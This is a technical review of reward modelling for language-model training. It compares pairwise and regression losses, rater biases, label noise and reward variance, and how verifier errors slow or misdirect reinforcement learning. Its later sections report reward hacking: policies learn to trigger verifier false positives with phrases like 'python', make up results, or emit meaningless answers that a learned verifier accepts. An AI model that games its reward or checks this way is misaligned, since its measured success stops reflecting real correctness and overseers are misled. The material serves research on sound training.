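| Who scores the answers | Answer A | Answer B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater scores both | 5 | 4 | A |
| Lenient rater scores both | 8 | 7 | A |
| Strict rater scores A, lenient rater scores B | 5 | 7 | B |

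Suppose answer A merits a 7 and answer B a 6, but a different rater scores each one. If B's rater scores 3 points higher than A's rater would, B appears 2 points better, and a scorer trained to reproduce the ratings learns the wrong order. Either rater would choose A if asked to compare the two, because the rater's offset b applies to both answers and cancels: (7 + b) − (6 + b) = 1.

Offsets shared by every answer to a prompt cancel in the same way. If raters mark every answer to a hard prompt 3 points lower, a regression model has to learn those 3 points as well as the differences between the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that any such constant does not affect the pairwise loss. GRPO would subtract it anyway.

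A developer can get the same benefit from ratings by having one rater score all the answers to a prompt and using only the differences between the scores. Comparing two answers removes only the rater biases that affect both equally, so a rater's preference for long answers still affects the result when one answer is longer.

Comparing answers to the same prompt can discard useful information. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reward models learned more from comparisons between answers to different prompts, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. Classifiers also generally did better than Bradley–Terry models. But these experiments used a reward model instead of human raters to judge quality, so they didn't test whether comparisons help by cancelling out a rater's harshness or leniency.

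### What each loss penalises

The two losses also penalise different mistakes. Suppose two answers have true ratings of 4.2 and 4.0, and we compare two pairs of predictions for them.

| Predicted scores | Mean squared error | Pairwise loss | What GRPO learns from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 4.1 | 0.01 | 0.69 | Nothing |
| 3.2 and 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | The right order |

Regression strongly favours the first predictions, even though they are useless for a group-relative update, while the pairwise loss favours the second. The size of the pairwise loss's gradient with respect to the gap between two scores is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability of the labelled choice. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 when the preferred answer leads by 1 point and 0.05 when it leads by 3. Once the model scores good answers well above terrible ones, most of the remaining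 gradient comes from pairs that it scores closely or ranks in the wrong order.

A sufficiently accurate regression model would also rank the outputs correctly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on the error in predicted preferences, measured as a difference between probabilities. But even a small error can prevent the model from ranking the outputs. In the example, equal scores predict a 50% preference, while the true ratings imply 55%, so the model fails to identify the better output with an error of only five percentage points.

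The pairwise loss doesn't guarantee fine distinctions. *OR Else* (2026) trained a small network on top of a frozen language model, using 8,000 preference pairs. The network ordered only 60 to 61% of pairs correctly, even on its training data.

The choice of pairs also matters. A developer who wants a scorer to rank good answers needs pairs in which both answers are good, because comparing each with a very poor answer gives little information about which is better. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which people prefer A to a poor answer C 99% of the time, and B to C 98% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they should then prefer A to B 67% of the time. If a trained model puts the first figure at 98.01% instead, its prediction for A against B falls to 50%. If it puts the first figure at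 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% (the paper prints 96%).

### Judging side by side

Böhm and colleagues left open whether people judge more accurately when they see two items together. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers, randomly assigning each worker either to score items one at a time or to choose between items in pairs. They then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items each worker had scored higher.

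| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Direct comparison produced fewer errors in every task. Both scores in each converted comparison came from the same worker, so any constant harshness cancelled out, and the extra errors must have come from scoring itself. Comparing also took only about a quarter to three quarters as long, partly because workers give one answer per pair instead of two.

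The smallest gain was for taglines, the task most like judging a language model's writing. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the table shows how often workers disagreed on those two tasks. The study also found that comparisons give better final estimates only if their errors are rare enough, because a comparison carries at most one bit of information and a score can carry more. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

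### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on language-model outputs. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five-point scales, then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons thus recorded differences that the five-point scale missed, though a finer scale might have captured some of them.

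The team then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on either the ratings or the preferences. The table gives the models' accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench and on its Chat-Hard category, which Wang and colleagues describe as comparing good answers with great ones.

| Training | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression loss | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Preferences, basic pairwise loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
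| Preferences, loss with a margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Preferences, loss weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Preferences contained finer distinctions, but a model trained on them with the basic pairwise loss was less accurate than a regression model when responses were close in quality. One reason is that a binary label ignores the strength of the preference. The weighted loss counts a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one, which made up most of the difference. The margin loss, which didn't help here, subtracts the stated strength (1 to 3) from the difference between the two scores, so the model has to separate the scores further when the preference is strong.

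The researchers concluded that the label format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The best result came from using both formats. Differences of about a point could be chance, however, because they used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report.

The team also excluded from the pairwise models' training data the 22% of cases where the annotators' average preference rounded to zero, because the labels were too uncertain. This sensibly limits noise, but it removes the closest comparisons, from which the models might have learned the finest distinctions.

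Comparing can also mean giving the scorer both outputs at once. The Nvidia models that did this reached at most 90.0 on RewardBench. In robotics, by contrast, comparing pairs directly worked better than scoring each output separately. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model that compares two videos of robots at work, had a correlation of 0.655 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.325 for Bradley–Terry training on separate scores. Comparing pairs takes a lot of compute during policy training, since 16 outputs for one prompt make 120 pairs.

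### A translation metric trained on pairs

*ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) applied the pairwise loss to translation. Its model started from XLM-R-Large, a pretrained model with about half a billion parameters that also underlies COMET-22. COMET-22 learned to predict human ratings by regression, while ReMedy learned which of two translations had the higher rating. The table compares the two on translations that professionals assessed in 2022. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human scores.

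| Test | COMET-22 (one model) | ReMedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of translation systems | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| Pairs of single translations, average | 54.5% | 55.4% |
| English to German | 58.2% | 58.3% |
| English to Russian | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| Chinese to English | 55.7% | 55.8% |

The paper's text gives the gain for systems as 2.6 points, although its table shows 3.0. The gain for single translations, which is more relevant to reinforcement learning, was 0.9 points, and nearly all of it came from English to Russian. On a separate set with crowd workers' ratings, ReMedy led by only 0.2 points for both systems and single translations.

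Tan and Monz made pairs from existing ratings instead of collecting new comparisons, so a rater's harshness cancelled out only when the same person had scored both translations. For crowd ratings on a 100-point scale, they used only pairs at least 25 points apart, because smaller gaps are usually taken to mean equal quality. For professional assessments on a 25-point scale, they accepted gaps as small as 0.1.

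ReMedy also modified the pairwise loss, using the difference between the two ratings as a margin and adding a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3. In tests with a larger ReMedy of 2 billion parameters, the plain pairwise loss gave an average accuracy of 65.9% over the two levels, below the 68.7% of the much smaller COMET-22. The scores had drifted up to an average of 17, because the pairwise loss depends only on the difference between scores and doesn't constrain their overall level. Adding the penalty raised average accuracy to 72.9%. Adding the margin as well improved accuracy on single translations by 0.3 points but lowered it on systems by 1.1.

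The two metrics also process their input differently. COMET encodes the source, the translation and the reference separately before combining them, while ReMedy processes all three as one text. The comparison is good evidence that a pairwise loss can work well for a metric, but because of these differences it does not isolate the effect of the loss.

ReMedy was a slightly better training signal than XCOMET, a larger relative of COMET. In this test, a 9-billion-parameter ReMedy scored three translations of each sentence, and a 13-billion-parameter translation model was then trained to favour the higher-scoring ones.

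| Evaluation metric | 2022 test: XCOMET reward | 2022 test: ReMedy reward | 2023 test: XCOMET reward | 2023 test: ReMedy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 28.6 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 29.4 |
| COMET-22 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| CometKiwi | 81.9 | 82.3 | 76.9 | 77.1 |
| XCOMET | 90.2 | 90.3 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| ReMedy | 80.8 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 81.1 |

The policy trained with ReMedy scored higher in all ten comparisons, even those scored by XCOMET. Most of the gains were a few tenths of a point, and no human readers compared the translations. The two scorers differed in their underlying models as well as their losses. The policy trained on a fixed set of translations, so it could not generate new ones during training that exploited the scorer's errors, as it could in reinforcement learning.

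### Errors that look like quality

Preference labels are noisy. Before filtering, the Nvidia annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of preferences, at 0.489 out of 1. The team raised agreement to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropping pairs that remained disputed or tied.

The effect of label errors depends on whether they are random. If labellers would choose A over B 95% of the time, and a random 20% of labels then flip, the share of labels favouring A falls to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77%. The score gap that fits the labels shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2, but A still ranks first. With enough data, purely random errors narrow a reward model's score gaps without reversing its rankings.

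More labels of the same kind don't remove errors tied to a feature of the text. Suppose that labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits this by scoring the longer answer about 0.4 points higher, just as it would if that answer were better. Additional labels would only make this estimate more precise. In a group of equally good answers, length could then determine every advantage.

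Comparisons remove the effect of a rater's overall harshness, but not biases towards particular features of an answer. The best-documented bias is towards length. OpenAI's reward model, for example, undervalued edits that shortened a summary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *VRM* that policies could exploit such learned associations by repeating key phrases or adding irrelevant detail. Ratings can contain the same biases, so this is a weakness of human labels in general.

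Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared random and feature-dependent errors in simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, rather than in language tasks. A program judged which of two stretches of behaviour had the higher true reward, and the researchers flipped 10 to 40% of its labels. They then trained with RIME, a method that tries to detect and correct wrong labels.

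One type of noise flipped the labels of the pairs that the reward model scored closest together. On HalfCheetah, a running task, this often reduced performance far more than the same number of random flips. The table shows the average final reward over five runs.

| Share of labels flipped | HalfCheetah, random flips | HalfCheetah, flips on close pairs | Walker, random flips | Walker, flips on close pairs |
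|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 550 | 848 | 918 |
| 20% | 555 | 455 | 633 | 674 |
| 30% | 473 | 182 | 363 | 498 |
| 40% | 309 | 2 | 120 | 113 |

On Walker, the walking task, the same noise was usually less harmful than random flips. Results varied widely between runs, but Li and colleagues found that, at a 10% error rate, feature-dependent noise hurt more than random noise in 83% of cases across the three main tasks and the various types of feature-dependent noise. RIME is designed for random errors and looks for labels that contradict the reward model's predictions. A wrong label on a close pair barely contradicts them, so it is hard to detect.

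Mistakes on close pairs can also do little harm if the two behaviours are almost the same. When a small vision-language model labelled images of a balancing pole, it was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly on similar images. The system trained on its labels finished with a reward of −201, compared with −2,237 for a system trained on labels with the same rate of random errors. Larger labelling models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes did more harm than random errors.

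These experiments suggest that developers of language models should ask which labels are wrong as well as how many. They do not show how much damage a preference for long or confident answers would do. Wrong labels are a particular problem for the pairwise loss because it corrects the scores most strongly on pairs that the model ranks against the label. If the label is wrong, the correction moves the scores in the wrong direction.

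### When the more accurate scorer teaches less

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs it ranks correctly. A scorer that captures finer differences should do better on this measure, but it may not train a better policy.

In an early example, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different stages of their own training. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 64 to 77% for judging facts, 49 to 69% for relevance and 44 to 70% for completeness. For all three, the best language model was trained with a reward model of moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues suspected that the most accurate reward models had overfitted. But the final judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 70 to 78%, so some of the language models that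 scored best may have benefited from the judges' errors.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a clearer explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They treated an existing reward model as the true measure of quality, which let them calculate every other scorer's accuracy. They then trained five reward models with the pairwise loss, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth scorer by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

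| Scorer | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on a public dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| None from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True order, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

A reward model's accuracy depends on which model produced the test outputs. Of the five trained reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on the public dataset had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own outputs, which are the only ones a reward model scores during the policy's training. A developer who chooses a reward model by its accuracy on a standard benchmark could easily pick the wrong one.

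Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Reward variance does. It is the average squared distance between an output's score and the mean score, over outputs the policy is likely to write for one prompt. Suppose the true order of four answers is A, B, C, D. One scorer gives them 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which orders all six pairs correctly. Another gives them 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which orders only four pairs correctly. After subtracting the mean, the best answer has an advantage of 0.015 with the first scorer and 0.525 with the second, so the less accurate scorer pushes the policy towards the best answer 35 times as hard.

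Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how long training takes to raise the reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate scorer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, but the experimental results were consistent with it. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with the squeezed scorer than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model raised true quality faster than training on the true reward.

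After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of scorers, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but low in variance, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but true quality did not rise as much because that model was too inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

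How much variance matters depends on the algorithm. The main experiments used a method that subtracts a baseline from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO usually does divide by it, which would change the best answer's advantages in the example to 1.34 and 1.69, removing nearly all of the difference. In best-of-N selection, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice.

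Regression models trained on ratings tend to predict scores near the average when they are unsure, while the pairwise loss used with comparisons keeps pushing scores apart. Training on comparisons may therefore produce more useful variance in the scores as well as a better ranking. Razin and colleagues trained all five of their models with the pairwise loss, so their results do not test this.

### Changing only the loss

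A decisive experiment would change only the loss, keeping the same labels, policy training and backbone (the pretrained model the scorer is built on). One group of raters would score several answers to each prompt, with each rater scoring every answer to the prompts they are assigned. One copy of the backbone would learn to predict the ratings by regression, and another would learn to predict which answer in each pair was rated higher. A third could use the pairwise loss weighted by the difference between the two ratings, to measure the effect of discarding the size of that difference, as binary labels do.

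Böhm and colleagues did the first part on a small scale and found a slight gain from the pairwise loss. The missing part is to train policies with each scorer, repeat the runs several times, and have new readers compare the outputs without knowing which policy produced them. The scorers should also be tested on close pairs of the policy's own outputs, where any advantage in making fine distinctions should be largest.

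Pairwise scores have no natural unit, so the same KL penalty could keep one policy close to its starting point but barely constrain another. Rescaling both scorers' outputs to the same average spread would prevent this.

The experimenter would then keep the pairwise loss but replace the pairs derived from ratings with direct comparisons of the same answers by the same raters. This would test whether people judge answers better when they see them side by side.

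## When do a metric's errors slow training, and when do they misdirect it?

Like preference labels, a verifier (a program that checks answers) sometimes gives the wrong reward, and the policy trains on it. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Some errors only slow learning by weakening the training signal, but others reward one kind of wrong output so reliably that the policy learns to produce it.

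### Where the errors come from

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Some errors come from mistakes in the reference data. According to the review, about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong, and 62% of a sample of database-query problems had annotation errors. Other errors occur when the program extracts the final answer from the model's output. The choice of extraction rule alone can change a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

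Even when the reference is correct and the program checks the right part of the output, it may not recognise a correct answer written in a different form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected answers from several models and had GPT-4o decide which answers matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's decisions, including some on science questions, and agreed with it almost completely (0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The table shows the share of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct answers that three widely used rule-based verifiers accepted.

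| Verifier | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

One rejected answer gave an angle as 45°, where the reference was π/4 radians. The verifiers rejected correct answers more often when the questions were harder and more varied, and when stronger models wrote the answers. A rule that works well early in training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves. The rates also depend on which problems are tested, as the much lower figures from HERO's hard-to-check problems show.

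On mathematics, about 99% or more of the answers that the rules accepted were right. This figure, the precision, does not give the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers accepted. On Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face verifier had a precision of 98.8% and accepted 87.7% of right answers. Its false-positive rate would be about 1% if half of all the answers were right, but almost 10% if 90% were right, because the mistakes would then come from a much smaller pool of wrong answers.

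Unit tests more often err by accepting too much, because a program can pass a few tests and still fail on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, which lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19 to 29%. In another study, the original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the longer set had errors too. More tests do not always help. In one project, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

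### The gap between right and wrong answers

Let p be the false-positive rate and q the false-negative rate, and suppose that the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0. A right answer earns 1 unless the verifier rejects it, so its expected reward is 1 − q. A wrong answer earns 1 only if the verifier accepts it, so its expected reward is p. The gap between them is

J = (1 − q) − p = 1 − p − q

Statisticians call this Youden's index. If p is 0.10 and q is 0.30, a right answer earns 0.70 on average and a wrong one 0.10, so J, the gap between them, is 0.60. Training still favours right answers, but with a weaker signal than a perfect verifier would give. If J is zero, as with a coin toss, both kinds of answer earn the same on average and the reward contains no information about correctness. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more and training makes them more common.

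GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of the policy's answers to a question are right, the rates above give an average reward of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.49. In a large group, a right answer's advantage then exceeds a wrong answer's by 0.60 / 0.49, or 1.22, on average. With a perfect verifier, the difference would be 2.

J is usually well above zero at measured error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that on 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

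Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for a whole training run. In their simplest model, with one type of right output and one type of wrong output for a prompt, the share of wrong outputs w falls at the speed

η × (J / σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong outputs die out or take over. If J is positive, a noisy verifier eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, and the noise only makes training slower. The last two factors also make progress slow when nearly all outputs are wrong or nearly all are right.

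This result assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, that training lasts long enough, and that there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a smaller J lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

### Adding errors on purpose

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program, then flipped some of the results at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, and the table gives the average of five runs on 594 held-out problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of these problems.

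| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of each change fits the theory, but the last result is surprisingly extreme for a J only slightly below zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer outputs, which the software cut off and gave a reward of zero. That would have added false negatives and lowered J further. The experiment cannot show that the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one, because they all stopped after the same number of steps.

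Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one without false negatives did worse. Rad and colleagues say that this supports their prediction about the late stages of training, but under that prediction this verifier should have done better. Their formula fits better when applied to the start of training. Consider a prompt on which 13% of outputs are right. With only false negatives, rewards are rare and always go to right outputs, and GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes. With 70% false positives, most outputs earn a reward, so the right ones hardly stand out. In groups of eight, as in this experiment, the average difference in advantage between right and wrong outputs is about 0.75 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

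The calculation is symmetrical, so false negatives do more harm on a prompt where 87% of outputs are correct. For random errors, the common advice that false positives are worse may therefore hold only while the task is still hard for the policy.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar test in mathematics by Lv and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of questions flipped, which makes J 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

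Cai and colleagues (2025) found greater harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Llama-3.2-3B on noisy mathematics rewards lowered its score on ARC-C, a school science test, from 73.9 to 43.9. A policy can therefore lose abilities that the noisy task doesn't measure.

If a developer knows the false-positive rate p and the false-negative rate q, subtracting p from each reward and dividing by J = 1 − p − q removes the bias. With p at 0.10 and q at 0.30, a reward of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.17, so right answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO would cancel this rescaling, so Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after calculating the advantages. One correction needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. This correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial errors that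 depended on an answer's format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

### One output or the whole group

J measures how many errors a verifier makes, but not how they are distributed within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether that distribution matters by training Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems. Each problem had three unit tests, the policy wrote programs in groups of 16, and the reward was the share of tests passed. In one version, the researchers flipped every result in a group together. In others, they flipped all the results for a single program or just one test result. The table shows the best average reward on 90 other problems, measured by the correct tests.

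| Errors, each with a 10% chance | Best reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| All results for the whole group flip together | 0.891 |
| One test flips for the whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for one program flip | 0.864 |
| One test result for one program flips | 0.854 |

All the noisy versions have the same error rates, but independent errors on separate programs seem to do more harm than errors that flip a whole group. Most of these rows come from only two runs, although a second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern. In GRPO, flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens to 10% of groups, on average 80% of the signal remains (0.9 − 0.1). If each program is instead flipped independently at the same rate, only about 19% of groups of 16 programs contain no error (0.9^16).

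Even one flipped reward can cause training to reinforce a wrong output. If four outputs receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, only the right output has a positive advantage. If the verifier wrongly accepts the second output, the advantages become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and training reinforces the wrong output as strongly as the right one.

Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate at which whole groups flip. They averaged two measurements taken at fixed points late in each run, to avoid picking the run's luckiest moment.

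| Groups flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average late reward | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.355 |

The loss at 20% was 0.6 points, but with only four runs the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise was also relatively easy to learn under, because the researchers drew it afresh each time a problem came up, roughly 33 times in 260 steps, so the errors on any one problem could largely cancel out. They also left the penalty for failing to write a code block unchanged, and the policy could learn from that penalty even when half the groups were flipped.

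Gupta and Joshi say that Plesner and colleagues advise developers to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues withdraw that reading in the later version of their paper. They tested unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but swapping the two rates in their design leaves the advantages practically unchanged, so the experiment can't show which type of error is worse.

### Errors that a policy can learn

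The errors so far were random, meaning that a wrong answer's chance of acceptance did not depend on its content. Real verifiers tend to make systematic errors, which depend on some property of the question or the output, such as its format. A policy can learn to avoid a systematic false negative or to trigger a systematic false positive. The false positive is an exploitable error if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

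In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so the researchers could build in the errors they wanted and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions at every step, then tested them on 500 new sums.

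| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
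| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors slow training but have little effect on the final result. That is fair for Qwen, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half its correct answers. More steps might have closed that gap, but a developer with a fixed budget would end up with a weaker model.

The models easily avoided the systematic false negatives by changing their format. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that confused the detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but more slowly than usual. False negatives can do lasting damage if the policy cannot avoid them, for example when a verifier rejects every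 answer in one subject.

Accepting answers within 10% of the right one caused training to plateau. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers were close enough to pass, so almost every answer earned 1, which left little signal to learn from. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Training with it may have pushed the policy's answers consistently too high or too low.

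The two trigger words had different effects because the models associated them with different behaviour. A model that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote a short program, didn't run it, and made up the result.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a phrase. They sampled answers from the untrained model, calculated each answer's advantage with the perfect verifier, and averaged the advantages of the answers containing the phrase. A positive value means answers with the phrase are right more often than usual. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

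| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarded phrases associated with correct answers became more common along with those answers, and accuracy stalled. Rewarding a rare phrase associated with wrong answers did no harm, because the phrase became even rarer as the policy learned to answer correctly. Rewarding a common phrase associated with wrong answers, "reason step by", caused a collapse in which the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem.

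At the start of that run, the verifier accepted roughly 13% of wrong answers and rejected no right answers, so J was about 0.87. Random errors with a J of 0.5 lowered OLMo's score by 6 to 14 points, but this verifier, with its higher J, ruined the model. The formula for J treats all wrong answers alike, but here a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1 if it contained the phrase and 0 if it didn't. Training therefore made the phrase more common, which pushed the false-positive rate towards 100% and J towards zero. A developer who measured J only before training would have approved the verifier.

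An exploitable error misdirects training only if exploiting it earns enough reward to compete with correct answers. When "python" made the verifier accept an answer only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it and training was nearly normal. The policy must also be able to find the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in its answers, so the same faulty verifier did not harm its training.

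Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the answers usually still contained the trigger, which the policy learned to combine with correct working.

These experiments used simple arithmetic and planted errors, so they show that these effects can occur but not how often. The main results held across three repeated runs and, in a shorter test, on a model with 32 billion parameters.

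### Verifiers with their own errors

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers with naturally occurring errors, not ones added deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Hugging Face rule alone, and with the rule plus a model that rechecked the answers that the rule rejected. One of these models, general-verifier, came from another research group. The other, R1-Distill-Verifier, was a small reasoning model that they had fine-tuned to check answers. The table gives the best result from each run.

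| Training set | Test | Before training | Rule alone | Rule and general-verifier | Rule and R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The rule's false negatives moderately reduced the policy's gains. On the science questions, the rule rejected more than half of the correct answers, yet the policy still gained 5 points. Using general-verifier to accept some of those answers added another 3.6 points.

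R1-Distill-Verifier failed in a different way. On DeepscaleR, its rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell. The policy had learned to give meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. The table understates the damage because it shows each run's best point, before the worst of the decline.

Measurements on a fixed set of answers did not predict which verifier the policy would exploit. Combined with the rule, R1-Distill-Verifier had a precision of 98.3% on DeepscaleR and accepted 97.3% of correct answers. The same small model before fine-tuning, also combined with the rule, scored 98.6% and 96.8%. Yet the version without fine-tuning showed no sign of exploitation in training and produced the best policy on DeepscaleR, at 57.3. Huang and colleagues found that simple adversarial answers could fool it too, so it may have been safe only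 because the policy did not discover them.

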